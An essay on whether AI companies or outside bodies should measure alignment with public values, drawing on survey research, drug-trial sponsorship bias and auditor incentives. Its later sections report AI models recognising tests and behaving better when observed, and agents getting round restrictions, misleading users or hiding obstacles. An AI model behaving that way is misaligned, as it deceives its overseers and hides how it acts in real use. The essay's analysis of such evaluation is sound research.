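# Who should measure whether AI matches what people think: public measurement and measurement inside AI companies

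## What measuring alignment means, and who does it now

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems behave as people want. Most of this work now concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which people consult about health, careers and relationships. Measuring a model's alignment means giving it questions or tasks, comparing its answers with a standard and reporting the result. The companies that build the models run many of these tests on their own products and choose which results to publish. Universities, survey organisations and a few small independent projects run others.

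The European Social Survey, an academic survey that interviews random samples of residents across Europe, includes a question about how often women exaggerate claims of sexual harassment in the workplace. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compares people's answers to this and dozens of other survey questions about values with the answers of language models. Of the people surveyed, 13.2% gave no answer to the harassment question, one of the two highest rates in the set. At least one model refused to answer it at all, so the researchers left the question out of their main comparison.

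Several parties contributed to that small result. The survey's organisers put the question on a European questionnaire, collected the answers and published them, so anyone can check the 13.2%. The researchers then chose the question because it bears on values. The developer of the model that refused to answer shaped that refusal in training, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company meant the model to avoid this question or whether the refusal was a side effect of more general caution. The refusal also changed what the comparison covers, because the agreement scores use only questions that every model answered at least some of the time, and the two questions that people most often declined to answer have dropped out.

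### Two senses of "alignment"

Whether the refusal counts against the model depends on what "alignment" means. In one sense, *conformity to the developer's rules*, a model is aligned when it does what its maker intended and wrote down. The document that sets this out is called a *model specification*. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its own the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, has a constitution. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes the document as a shared framework for training and evaluation inside the company and a reference point that outsiders can criticise. OpenAI tests its models against the Model Spec and has published early results in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

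In the other sense, *agreement with public views*, a model is aligned when its answers and choices match those of a defined group of people. The choice of group can change the result. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) asked 500 people and 26 models for "reasonable" quantities in 25 legally relevant situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord gives before entering a home, or how many days the government can detain an immigrant before removal. The models' answers broadly matched the human ones, but they varied less, favoured governments and corporations more, and were closer to those of respondents who were white, male, older and more educated. The paper describes these last findings as suggestive and in need of more systematic study, but they are enough to make "agrees with the public" an incomplete claim without naming the group.

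A model can score well on agreement and badly on conformity, or the reverse. The World Values Survey asks whether people agree that "men make better business executives than women do". *SimBench* (2025), a collection of datasets for testing how well models simulate people, reprints the question from GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 survey questions that Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic assembled to compare models with national publics. If most people in a country agree with the statement, a model that reproduced their answers would endorse it most of the time. If its developer's rules forbid sexist generalisations, that model would score well on agreement and badly on conformity. Under the same rules, a model that always rejected the statement would score badly on agreement and well on conformity.

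On some real questions the two tests agree. For *CoVal*, a dataset that OpenAI released, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) had about 1,000 people rate and write criteria for good answers to contested prompts. One prompt asked whether a universal basic income would help the US economy. On average, participants rated a criterion that calls for arguments on both sides positively and one that calls for a clear, one-sided stance negatively. The Model Spec tells models to assume an objective point of view, so a model that sets out both sides would do well by the company's rules and by the participants' criteria. Hitzig and colleagues warn that other criteria may conflict with higher-level principles such as intellectual freedom or safety.

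It is harder to say how often the two senses differ. In OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), participants' rankings of answers matched those of a model applying the Spec about 80% of the time, with disagreements concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and critiques of pseudoscience or conspiracies. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes an Anthropic exercise in which about 1,000 people helped write a public constitution, only about half of which overlapped with the company's own. These figures do not conflict, because the first compares rankings of particular answers and the second compares written principles. Both come from companies studying their own rules. The difference in principles did affect behaviour. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that a model trained on the public constitution tended to reframe contentious topics positively instead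 of refusing them.

One way to join the two senses is to ask the public about the rules themselves. *Apertus* (2025), an open Swiss language model, has a charter of eleven principles, and its developers surveyed Swiss residents on whether they agreed with them. If people endorse the charter and the model follows it, then conforming to the charter is also a kind of agreement with the public. The endorsement is the weak point. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people readily approve abstract principles they have never seriously considered, and that "AI should be honest" and "AI should not deceive users" may draw different levels of support although they amount to the same rule.

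Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue against both targets in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They argue that an AI system should meet standards appropriate to its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, rather than match the preferences of its user, its developer or humanity at large. People already judge pharmacists this way, without asking whether their opinions match the neighbourhood's. But someone still has to decide what the role requires, and a survey is one of the few ways to include people outside the profession in that decision.

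### What 94 papers meant by "values"

Much of the research literature is vague about what AI should be aligned with. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, read 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. In this literature, a preference is usually a rater's choice between two answers from a model. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, cite the review in support of their questionnaire, on which users rate how well a system understands what matters to them and acts on it. In their example of what preferences miss, an assistant handling a teacher's email has a record of the teacher's past choices but not the values behind them. It turns down a student's request for more time after a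 family emergency because the teacher has turned down such requests before, though this time the teacher would have said yes.

The review also found that 91% of the papers named no specific group of people whose values the model should follow, a figure that matters more for measuring agreement with public views. Among the papers that used human raters, 77% did not give the number of raters.

Smart and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at Google, started from four heavily cited papers, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite them, and kept the 94 that dealt with values as a central concern. All four starting papers come from work on training models on human preferences, so papers that cite them will lean towards preferences, which partly explains the 82%. The scoring also involved judgement. Two people read each paper, and they agreed 75% of the time on whether it defined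 value and 86% of the time on whether it treated values as preferences. The paper reports overall agreement of around 85%, but the fifteen rows of its agreement table average about 70%. It is safe to conclude that most of these papers leave values undefined, but the exact figure is less reliable.

A separate review by McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025), *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, reached a similar conclusion. It covered 172 papers found through a different search. Some did not define value alignment, and the definitions in the others were diverse and often shallow. Only one person coded the papers, but the search did not start from the preference-learning papers.

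Smart and colleagues report that the European Parliament chose Anthropic's models to provide access to its archives based on the company's claim that its training method produces value-aligned systems. They also report that nobody had independently evaluated the claim. Because "alignment" has no agreed meaning, it is unclear what an evaluator would have tested.

### The data, and who holds it

An evaluator would also have needed *alignment data*, which covers five kinds of record. These usually have different *holders*, the bodies that keep the raw data and decide who may see it.

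| Kind of data | What it includes | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| People's answers | Survey responses, rankings of model answers, criteria that participants write | Survey organisations and universities, which often release them; companies, for the panels they pay |
| Models' answers | Replies to test questions | Anyone who can query the model; only the developer, for unreleased versions |
| Scoring rules | Formulas, lists of criteria, instructions for automated judges | Whoever built the test |
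| Records of real use (*usage data*) | Conversations, tasks, users' ratings | Normally only the developer |
| Training and test records | Training data, instructions to raters, results of internal tests | The developer, though open projects publish some of them |

For a released model, an outsider can assemble the first three kinds without anyone's permission, while a developer can assemble all five because it can also download the public surveys. Hitzig and colleagues, for example, scored an internal version of GPT-5 that complies more often with potentially harmful requests, and it matched participants' criteria least well of the five models they compared. Nobody outside OpenAI could have run that comparison, and outsiders would need OpenAI's permission to follow it up with other questions.

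### Public, participatory, independent

Critics of company testing ask for measurement that is public, participatory and independent, and often treat these as one demand. A measurement is *public* when outsiders can inspect its method and data and repeat it. It is *participatory* when members of the public supply the answers, and sometimes the questions or criteria. It is *independent* when the developer neither controls nor pays the body that runs it.

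The thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under a chatbot's answer are participatory but not public or independent, because users supply the verdicts while the developer keeps them and decides what they mean. A company that posts its own test questions, scoring code and model answers for anyone to rerun has made its measurement public, but it hasn't consulted the public or given up control. An *embedded evaluator*, an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to internal records, can be independent without publishing anything.

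Real projects tend to combine two of the properties. CoVal is public and participatory, because OpenAI released the criteria that its participants wrote, but OpenAI also recruited the participants, generated the prompts and did the scoring. DilemmaDash is an online game in which players choose between courses of action in a moral dilemma and see how others chose. The project puts the same dilemmas to AI systems and places people and machines on one map. It was founded on the complaint that without outside benchmarks, meaning fixed tests for comparing models, companies "largely grade themselves". By its own account it depends on no single lab. It has committed to publishing its full dataset and method, but it will not be public until outsiders can download both.

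None of the three properties makes a sample representative. DilemmaDash's participants are whoever turns up. OpenAI's participants lived in 19 countries but had to read English. The PRISM survey did better in part. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes it as drawing 1,500 English-speaking people from 75 countries, with census-representative samples for the UK and the US. PRISM asked them to write, in their own words, how an AI should behave. Because the answers are public, other researchers could reanalyse them and see their limits. The average reply was 40 words long, so it probably records what came to mind first.

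### The links in a measurement

Every measurement of agreement goes through the same steps, whoever runs it, and each step requires a choice that can change the result. The study of legal reasonableness by Patel and colleagues shows most of these steps.

The first step is choosing questions. Patel and colleagues took thirteen from an earlier survey and wrote twelve more, so a legal scholar's view of what matters determined what was asked. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) splits this step into deciding which aspects of a model's behaviour count and deciding who defines them. For example, a test of "harmlessness" can give raters a detailed definition that encodes one view, or it can record their differing views by letting them apply their own definitions.

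Patel and colleagues recruited their human participants on Prolific, a website where researchers pay for survey answers. They asked roughly half of them for a reasonable quantity and the rest for an ideal one. They also trimmed extreme answers, which narrows the spread of human answers.

Wording and setting matter when questioning models too. The study asked each model every question twenty times and told it to give a number without reasoning, which is not how most people use a chatbot. Some researchers also use models to stand in for the people surveyed. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026), models including GPT-6 Sol answered eight questions in the roles of 640 invented citizens, and the results missed real survey shares by around 30 percentage points for almost every way of posing the questions. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026)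 reports a far smaller error, equivalent to moving about 6% of the answers, for a system tested on survey families included in its training. Even a model that forecasts a population's views perfectly may give its own users quite different answers.

Scoring turns the two sets of answers into a number, which can leave out a lot. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (2026) reports that three leading models gave the same moral verdict as the majority of human annotators 88 to 89% of the time, but that models and people distributed their reasons differently, which a score based only on verdicts would not capture.

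Outsiders can test only the models and records they can access. Patel and colleagues reached their 26 models through the interfaces that developers offer to programmers, so they could measure how the models reply to a bare question, but they did not have the real conversations in which people ask about landlords and contracts.

The last step is keeping and publishing the data. Whoever holds it decides whether others can repeat the work, correct it or use the same answers to study a new question. GlobalOpinionQA's licence lets others copy and adapt the dataset for non-commercial purposes, so a critic who dislikes Anthropic's selection of questions can make a different one.

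## The arguments over whether companies should measure their own products

Critics of companies measuring their own products make four arguments with different premises, so a company can answer one without answering the others. Some hold that a seller cannot judge its own product fairly (conflict of interest). Others hold that choosing an AI system's values is a public decision (legitimacy), that nobody should believe a result they cannot check (checkability), or that whoever picks the questions decides what a test can find (agenda). For example, Anthropic's release of GlobalOpinionQA let critics replace its choice of survey questions but gave them no say over how it trains Claude, which will satisfy some critics and not others.

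### Conflict of interest

DilemmaDash's complaint that AI companies grade themselves rests on three premises. A developer gains when its model looks well aligned. Measuring alignment involves judgement in wording questions, scoring answers and deciding what to publish. And people with a stake in a result tend to make those judgements in their own favour, whether or not they mean to.

Revenue can influence alignment work without anyone acting in bad faith. *The Artificiality of Alignment*, an essay published in The Gradient around the time of Meta's Llama 2 model, accepts that people at OpenAI are genuinely interested in the research and that there is nothing wrong with building products. But it argues that revenue still shapes the organisation's decisions, so alignment work "often turns into product development in disguise". OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their models to be helpful, harmless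 and honest, and Anthropic used the same three words to sell Claude.

Medicine has good evidence on the premise about how people use their discretion. Drug companies fund an estimated 70% of clinical trials, and governments, universities and rival firms often test the same drugs.

Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared drug and medical device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). They did as well as the others on most standard checks for bias and better on blinding, which means hiding who is getting which treatment, but their conclusions agreed with their results less often.

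These ratios alone do not prove bias, since companies might pay for trials of the drugs most likely to work. To address this, Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, studied antidepressants and antipsychotics for which different funders had tested exactly the same combinations of drugs. Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, was the sole funder of fourteen trials comparing Effexor with Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in twelve. Effexor did better in one of the three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations on a base of 0.35.

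Most of that gap came from selective publication. Trials were more likely to be published when the sponsor's drug did well, and the gap narrowed when Oostrom added the unpublished ones. Differences in dose, trial length and patients did not explain it. From 2005, leading medical journals would publish only registered trials, and the gap shrank, though other norms of openness were changing in the same years.

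AI companies can select results in the same way, because they run many tests and choose which to publish. The 49% figure does not carry over to AI, where the effect could be larger or smaller. Psychiatric trials share standard outcome measures, but alignment has no agreed scale, so an AI company has more chances to choose a favourable measure. On the other hand, AI companies may have less incentive to do so, because efficacy sells drugs and it is less clear that agreeing with the public sells chatbots. That could change if large buyers ask for such agreement, and the European Parliament's choice of Anthropic suggests that claims about values already matter to some of them.

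Outsiders can also retest a released model cheaply, whereas a late-stage drug trial costs $35 million on average. Selective publication should therefore do the most damage when the results come from unreleased models or records of real use, because nobody else can run those tests.

An outside tester still has a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting plants had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent technicians repeat the readings and found that 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. This happened even though an audit firm could serve a plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Plants that reported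 paying for an audit paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit would have cost more than that at most of these plants, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements.

Those figures come from plants that stayed on the usual terms. Over the same two years, the researchers changed the terms for the other half of their 473 plants, chosen at random. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a common fund, had technicians recheck a fifth of the readings without warning and, in the second year, tied auditors' pay to accuracy. False reports of compliance were 80% less likely at these plants, and their average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations. Auditors who worked under both sets of terms at once reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from using different auditors. Because the same plants got all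 four changes, it is unclear from this experiment whether ending direct payment alone would have been enough.

The evidence on financial audits is less clear. *Non-audit service fees and financial reporting quality*, a meta-analysis, found that companies' accounts tend to be worse when their auditor earns more from them for other services, though the underlying studies were not uniform. *Audit Committee Characteristics As Determinants Of Nonaudit Fees In UK FTSE350 Companies* cites another meta-analysis, of 162 studies, in which higher fees for the audit itself went with better audits. Both findings make sense if thorough audits cost more and auditors who sell a client other services risk losing that business. If so, a client's power to withdraw work after bad news is a greater danger than payment itself, and an AI evaluator faces that danger when its next contract depends on the developer.

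### Legitimacy

Even if a company removed every bias from its tests, critics could still object that it had no right to choose the values it tested for. *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One*, an essay by a former manager at an online organisation governed by its members' votes, raises this objection by asking, "Whose values? Who decided them? Who is accountable if things go wrong?"

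Steingrüber and Baum (2025) argue in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that a company cannot justify its AI's rules by proving them correct, because reasonable people disagree about what is right, whether there is a single right answer, and how anyone could know it. The rules still limit what people can do. For example, a shopping assistant may refuse to buy meat, or a self-driving car may refuse to exceed a certain speed. Giving the people affected a say in the rules might provide the missing justification.

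Steingrüber and Baum find difficulties at every step. Any public procedure assumes contested values, such as equal votes, that somebody could reasonably reject. Company boards and expert panels face the same difficulty, since somebody has to justify their authority too. A more serious difficulty is that people who disagree deeply may share only a few thin principles, too few to govern how an AI system behaves, so whoever fills in the rest does so without the public's backing.

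In *Decentralising LLM Alignment*, Peter and Devlin (2025) argue that developers decide what counts as "harmful" and "helpful", and that these decisions spread because other companies build products on the same models. They describe existing public participation exercises as consultative, meaning that people give their views but have no power over the finished model. Their example is Anthropic's public constitution, from which the company adopted only one publicly voted principle in its later models.

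The legitimacy argument is more about who sets a standard than who applies it. Steingrüber and Baum make the same distinction for training, where a company can use one technique to instil rules that come from philosophers or from a public vote. A company could likewise test its model against a standard the public had chosen. The argument does count against a company choosing the standard alone, because choosing a test that treats refusing to discuss a topic as safe, for example, means taking a position on what people should be able to discuss.

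### Checkability

In explaining its purpose, DilemmaDash calls a benchmark that only one organisation can see "a marketing claim". The argument is that every measurement involves choices and mistakes, which other people find by examining the method and data and repeating the work. If they cannot do that, they can trust the result only as far as they trust whoever reports it.

Smart and colleagues had no product to defend, but their agreement figures contain a discrepancy. Readers can catch it, whatever the team's motives, because the team published the underlying table.

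People can also be wrong about their own conduct. The James Lind Library, a website on the history of fair tests in medicine, describes a study by Chan and colleagues that compared 274 trial protocols from a Danish ethics committee with the later reports. Whether an outcome was reported depended partly on its statistical significance. The trial investigators denied suppressing data, and only the comparison with the protocols revealed that they had. AI companies rarely file their internal test plans with an outside body, so outsiders usually cannot make that comparison.

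DilemmaDash also warns of "invisible drift", in which a model's trade-offs may shift from one version to the next without outsiders learning what changed. Detecting this requires asking the same questions in the same way over several years. A company can do this privately, but if it changes the test between versions, the public cannot tell whether the model or the test has changed.

If test questions are public, a developer can train its model on them. Frazier and Reddie (2026), in *The Government Is Choosing AI Models. Who Chooses Their Values?*, argue for testing the AI that public bodies use against the judgement of representative panels, and they would keep the questions secret until the test. Publishing the questions afterwards would let others check the result, but developers could then train on them, so someone would have to pay for new ones.

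### Agenda

Any test covers a small part of what a model does. Its author can leave out a topic without falsifying anything, perhaps because the answers would be embarrassing or because the topic never occurred to them.

OpenAI once invited proposals for democratic ways of guiding AI. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* argues that OpenAI in effect asked "how can systems like ours improve democracy?" (the essay's paraphrase, not OpenAI's words) when it should have asked how it could develop its systems democratically. The criticism is still a fair example of the problem. A company that frames a call this way assumes that AI belongs in democratic decision-making, and most of the proposals it receives will be based on the same assumption.

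Drug companies influence their results in a similar way. Oostrom found that they tend to compare their drugs with weaker ones, and describes a Merck trial whose stated purpose was to show that its painkiller Vioxx caused fewer stomach problems than a rival drug. Such choices may be one reason that Cochrane could not explain the advantage of sponsored studies with the standard checks, which mostly cover how researchers ran a study, not why they chose the comparison.

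Outsiders also set the agenda when they choose the questions. DilemmaDash's players can respond only to the dilemmas in its library. Frazier and Reddie would have experts brief their panels on technical subjects, and concede that the resulting score would be "only as good as the committee that built the record". The agenda argument therefore supports having several bodies write questions, and letting participants add their own, more than it supports taking measurement away from companies.

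### The case for the developer

Customers and regulators hold the developer responsible when a model gives harmful advice, so it has reason to find faults early. It also knows the model best. It can test versions that nobody else has, see how people use the released ones and fix the faults it finds. It has money, and its research can benefit others at little extra cost, as published drug trials do. The better blinding in industry-sponsored studies is some evidence that parties with a stake in the result can be more careful than others.

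Being responsible for a product gives a company a reason to look for faults, but a much weaker reason to disclose them. Drug companies were responsible for their drugs, yet unfavourable trials still tended to go unpublished. A developer knows its model better than outsiders do, but it has no special knowledge of public opinion, and measuring whether the two agree requires knowing both. Survey organisations are better placed to measure public opinion.

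Separating testing from sales inside a company might preserve some of the advantage. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of a credit-rating agency in which the internal team that monitored ratings judged complex debt products more accurately than the business-oriented team that issued them. The monitoring team was able to judge accurately even though it worked for a company with a stake in the ratings. Investors would have done better with that team's view, but the ratings they received came from the other team.

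Defenders of the companies can also point to competition. If one assistant won't help someone buy meat, that person can use another or go to a shop. Steingrüber and Baum compare this to a supermarket that sells only vegan food, which restricts what its customers can buy but coerces nobody as long as other shops are open. On this view, keeping several differently aligned systems available protects people, so no public vote on values is needed.

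This works only if the alternatives differ, switching is easy, and the person affected is the one who chooses. The last condition often fails in government. Frazier and Reddie report that the Los Angeles Superior Court has brought in an AI company to help with research, drafting and case management. Someone with a case before that court cannot take it to a court that uses a different model.

Customers also need to know how the products differ. According to Frazier and Reddie, *The Washington Post* tested leading models on policy questions and found that only Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave neutral answers at least half the time, while ChatGPT-5.5 leaned left in the vast majority of cases. This partly supports the defenders, since the models do differ. But the evidence came from a newspaper, so competition between developers is as much a reason for outside measurement as an alternative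 to it.

### Whether public opinion is a proper standard

Some objections apply no matter who compares AI with public opinion. One is that the public may not have a single opinion. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* reports that 49% of participants in the PRISM survey asked for truthfulness, and fewer than a quarter asked for any other given value. Of those who asked for truthfulness, some wanted claims to have sources, some wanted expert opinion and some wanted unpopular views included. The percentages are approximate, because the two people who sorted a shared sample of the replies by value agreed only moderately, but the replies clearly varied.

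Frazier and Reddie make the same point about abortion, firearms and immigration, where averaging the two sides produces a position that almost nobody holds. On such questions, they propose asking whether a model can put each side's case fairly instead of comparing it with the midpoint. Publishing the spread of answers by group would also show readers which people a model agrees with.

Where there is a majority view, it may be wrong. The usual defence of majorities is Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose there is a right answer, and each voter independently has a 60% chance of finding it. The majority among 11 voters is then right about 75% of the time, and the majority among 101 voters about 98% of the time. But if each voter has only a 40% chance, the majority among 101 is right only about 2% of the time. Real voters also influence one another and follow the same news, so their judgments aren't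 independent, though weaker versions of the theorem allow for some of this. Steingrüber and Baum add that anyone who argues for public input because nobody knows the right values cannot easily assume that a vote will find them.

Majorities can also be hostile to minorities. *Democratising AI alignment*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defends public input but warns that simple polling could reinforce harmful cultural biases. It proposes that a wide public set priorities after some basic teaching about AI, and that experts turn these into technical rules. The experts could override the public on safety if they gave reasons.

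The author later lost much of this faith and added a note giving three reasons: a growing fear of "populist drift", the lack of time to educate the public before AI matches or surpasses human abilities, and the difficulty of getting companies to use public input meaningfully. The author now leans towards basic values like those in human rights, with advice from both experts and the public and some room for people to customise their own systems.

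The change of mind deserves attention because it comes from a former advocate, but the note describes a worry rather than a new finding. The original post mentions that Anthropic's model trained on public input showed less bias. This is some evidence against the worry, though it comes from one exercise that involved only Americans. The third reason is a complaint about companies, not about the public. All three reasons concern letting the public steer a model's training, which goes further than finding out where the public and the model disagree.

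A company may also be right to depart from public opinion even when the public is neither ignorant nor hostile, as judges and officials do when the law or specialised knowledge requires it. Steingrüber and Baum describe a rule experts could use to decide under moral uncertainty without asking the public. The experts would list the competing moral views, weight each by how likely it is to be true, score each option on every view and choose the option with the highest weighted total.

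Suppose a developer gives a 70% weight to the view that ordering meat for a customer is mildly good, worth 1 point, and 30% to the view that it is seriously wrong, worth minus 10. The total is 0.7 minus 3, or minus 2.3, so if refusing scores zero, the assistant should refuse. With weights of 95% and 5%, the total is 0.45, and the assistant should place the order. Under this rule, the disagreement about meat becomes a disagreement about the weights, and a company that sets them privately has not answered the legitimacy argument.

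### Measuring a gap without closing it

The best reply to most of these objections is that measuring a gap does not oblige anyone to close it. Frazier and Reddie accept that a close match with the public rewards "similarity, not quality", and that officials may find good legal or technical reasons for a model to differ. They oppose differences that nobody knows about. A developer that trains its model to reject a sexist majority view can publish the gap, point to the rule that produced it and defend the rule. Without measuring the gap, it could not tell whether it was departing from public opinion on purpose or by accident.

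The reply is weaker once a score has consequences, as it would under Frazier and Reddie's own proposal. They call their measure public reasoning fidelity and want the closest-matching models to get a significant advantage in government purchasing. Developers would then have a reason to train models to agree with the panels, even where the panels were mistaken. Frazier and Reddie acknowledge this danger and compare it to flattery.

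Even with no rule attached, a published ranking would invite headlines about which company is most out of touch, and some companies would change their models to avoid those headlines. Publishing each gap between a model and public opinion alongside the developer's reason for it, instead of a ranking, would reduce this pressure but not remove it. A company could still object that readers will see the number and skip the reason. This objection concerns how results are presented, and it applies equally to the flattering numbers that companies publish about themselves.

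### Which disputes evidence can settle

No amount of data would settle some of these disagreements, because they are about values. One is whether a majority's view should have authority over a system that minorities also use. Another is whether a refusal wrongs the person refused when another product would have complied.

Other disagreements are factual, though people often argue about them as matters of principle. Outsiders can test whether company results flatter the company by putting the same questions to the same released model and comparing their scores with the published ones. Whether customers have a real choice depends on how far rival models differ, which outsiders can measure by putting the same questions to each model. If a developer trains its model to do well on the test, the model should score higher on published questions than on secret ones of the same kind. The fear of populist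 drift implies that majorities will often pick answers that violate basic rights, and a survey can count how often they do.

Researchers can also test whether people's answers last by asking the same people again after they have read the arguments on each side. If many change their minds, someone still has to decide whether the first or second answers count as the public's view.

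## How AI companies measure alignment and use public input

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model the most intelligent and most aligned available from any company. *GPT-6 Astra*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, asks what OpenAI meant by "aligned" and why it ranked Astra above Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's rival model. In December, OpenAI published *How we measure alignment* (2026), which describes its fixed tests, observation during training and deployment, and adversarial auditing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

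Only part of this evidence could support a comparison with a competitor. OpenAI, like anyone else, can ask Claude test questions, but it cannot watch Anthropic train Claude or read what Claude's users type. A claim to have the most aligned model in the world therefore depends largely on evidence that outsiders could also collect, and on whose definition of "aligned" the test questions use.

### Fixed tests

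A fixed test gives the same tasks to one model after another. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI обнаружила слепую зону безопасности ИИ* (2026), a Russian-language news report on the December account, says OpenAI builds these tests around safety problems it already knows about. It uses them to compare generations of models, catch a new model doing worse than an old one and check that a fix has worked. Many of the tasks are for agents, which are models that carry out jobs with software tools. The tests check whether an agent gets round restrictions, misleads the user, acts without permission, reveals confidential information, exceeds its access rights or hides an obstacle that kept it from finishing.

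These tests measure whether a model follows its developer's rules. Most people would probably want the same things from an assistant, but the tests don't measure public opinion, and people could disagree about the details. For example, if someone tells an agent to sort out a trip to Lisbon, OpenAI has to decide whether that counts as permission to buy the ticket.

OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, a fixed set of scenarios designed to cover as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a small number of examples (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's newer models score higher than its older ones. The company believes most of the improvement is genuine, but accepts that a small part comes from judging older models by newer rules. For example, if the Spec once told models to avoid a topic and now tells them to discuss it, an older model loses points for still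 avoiding it.

Outsiders could estimate the size of this effect by scoring each model against both the old and the new text, because OpenAI has released the Spec into the public domain and set up a public archive for successive versions. Model Spec Evals is therefore a company test that is also public, at least for models that outsiders can still access. However, OpenAI writes the Spec to describe behaviour up to about three months ahead of its current models, so a model can fail a scenario because its training has not caught up with the rule.

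### When a model recognises a test

A test predicts how a model will behave in use only if the model would act the same way in both settings. According to RBC-Ukraine, OpenAI finds that more capable models notice signs that their environment is artificial and change their behaviour to suit what the developer seems to expect. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. The signs might be a company that exists only in three emails, or a secret file placed where the model has to look.

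Test results are less reliable when a model can recognise that it is being tested. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model breaks a rule in 5% of real tasks, recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly whenever it recognises one. It will fail 1% of the tests. If its successor breaks the rule in 10% of real tasks but recognises 95% of tests, it will fail only 0.5%, so it will look twice as reliable even though it breaks the rule twice as often in real tasks. Recognition especially distorts comparisons between model generations, one of the main uses of fixed tests, because newer models tend to be better at recognising tests.

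Tests can also make models look worse than they are in real work. RBC-Ukraine mentions an OpenAI study of "metagaming", which roughly means reasoning about how testers will judge the work. Models that scored higher on metagaming followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases, possibly because they treat a warning in a test as part of the puzzle. A developer therefore cannot correct for models recognizing tests simply by assuming that they behave worse in real work than in tests.

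OpenAI's remedy is to make test environments as realistic as possible. Real work is the best material for this, but it is mostly available only to developers.

Questionnaires have a similar problem. A multiple-choice question about whether men make better executives is very different from a manager's request for help choosing between two candidates. A model could answer the first without bias and still give biased advice on the second.

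### Observation during training and use

OpenAI also monitors its models during training and internal use, and simulates deployment. It says a model might depart from the Spec despite training because training can teach unintended behaviour and cannot cover every situation that arises once millions of people use a product. It also says a model can learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason, which shows only when the situation changes.

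An episode at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 illustrates the value of watching models in use. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks exposed kinds of failure that the existing pre-release tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests based on the failures, worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, added monitoring that follows the whole course of a task, and gave users more control. It then restored limited access. The company explains that a model that works on a hard problem for a long time has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

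OpenAI found the failures through internal observation during a limited trial. They showed that passing the earlier tests had guaranteed little. Nobody outside the company could have observed the failures, and the public knows about them because OpenAI chose to describe them. Outsiders cannot tell how many similar episodes a developer has kept to itself, a problem that unpublished drug trials also create.

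Staff also spot some faults more easily than others. An engineer who sees an agent delete the wrong folder knows something has gone wrong, but may not notice that the model's advice about caring for elderly parents would strike most people in India as strange. This kind of observation reveals departures from what the company intends, but a company can intend something that much of the public would reject.

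### Adversarial auditing

OpenAI's remaining method uses AI agents to look for violations that ordinary use and fixed tests don't reveal, and to test how well the safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. RBC-Ukraine reports that the results depend on the auditors' access and resources, and do not show how often a fault occurs in use. For example, if an auditor gets a model to reveal a password on the 9,000th attempt, the developer learns that this can happen and may be able to block that route, but still doesn't know whether one user in a thousand or one in a billion will see it.

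An audit that finds no problems is difficult to interpret unless readers know how hard the auditors looked for them. Four outside organisations started assessments inside OpenAI in November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

OpenAI argues that the three methods together give stronger evidence than any one of them, which is reasonable because they fail in different ways. For example, a model that recognises a fixed test may still slip up during a long task for an employee. But combining the methods does not widen the standard they apply, which is the company's own intentions. In announcing the account, OpenAI said it wanted to know whether models will "behave as intended".

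### Values in real conversations

Users' conversations come closer to showing how a model treats the public. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) used Anthropic's records to study the values Claude expresses to users. They randomly sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 on the free and Pro versions of Claude.ai, most of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They then used a language model to remove conversations in which Claude's replies relied mainly on facts, which left 308,210 (44%) in which Claude had to exercise judgement.

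Privacy is the main obstacle to this kind of research, even for the company that holds the records. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to get around it. *Clio*, the paper that introduced the tool, compares it to Google Trends, which shows what large numbers of people search for without showing who they are. In the values study, Claude models read each conversation and gave it short labels that left out private details. The system then dropped any label that appeared in only one or a few conversations, and a final check looked for any private information that remained.

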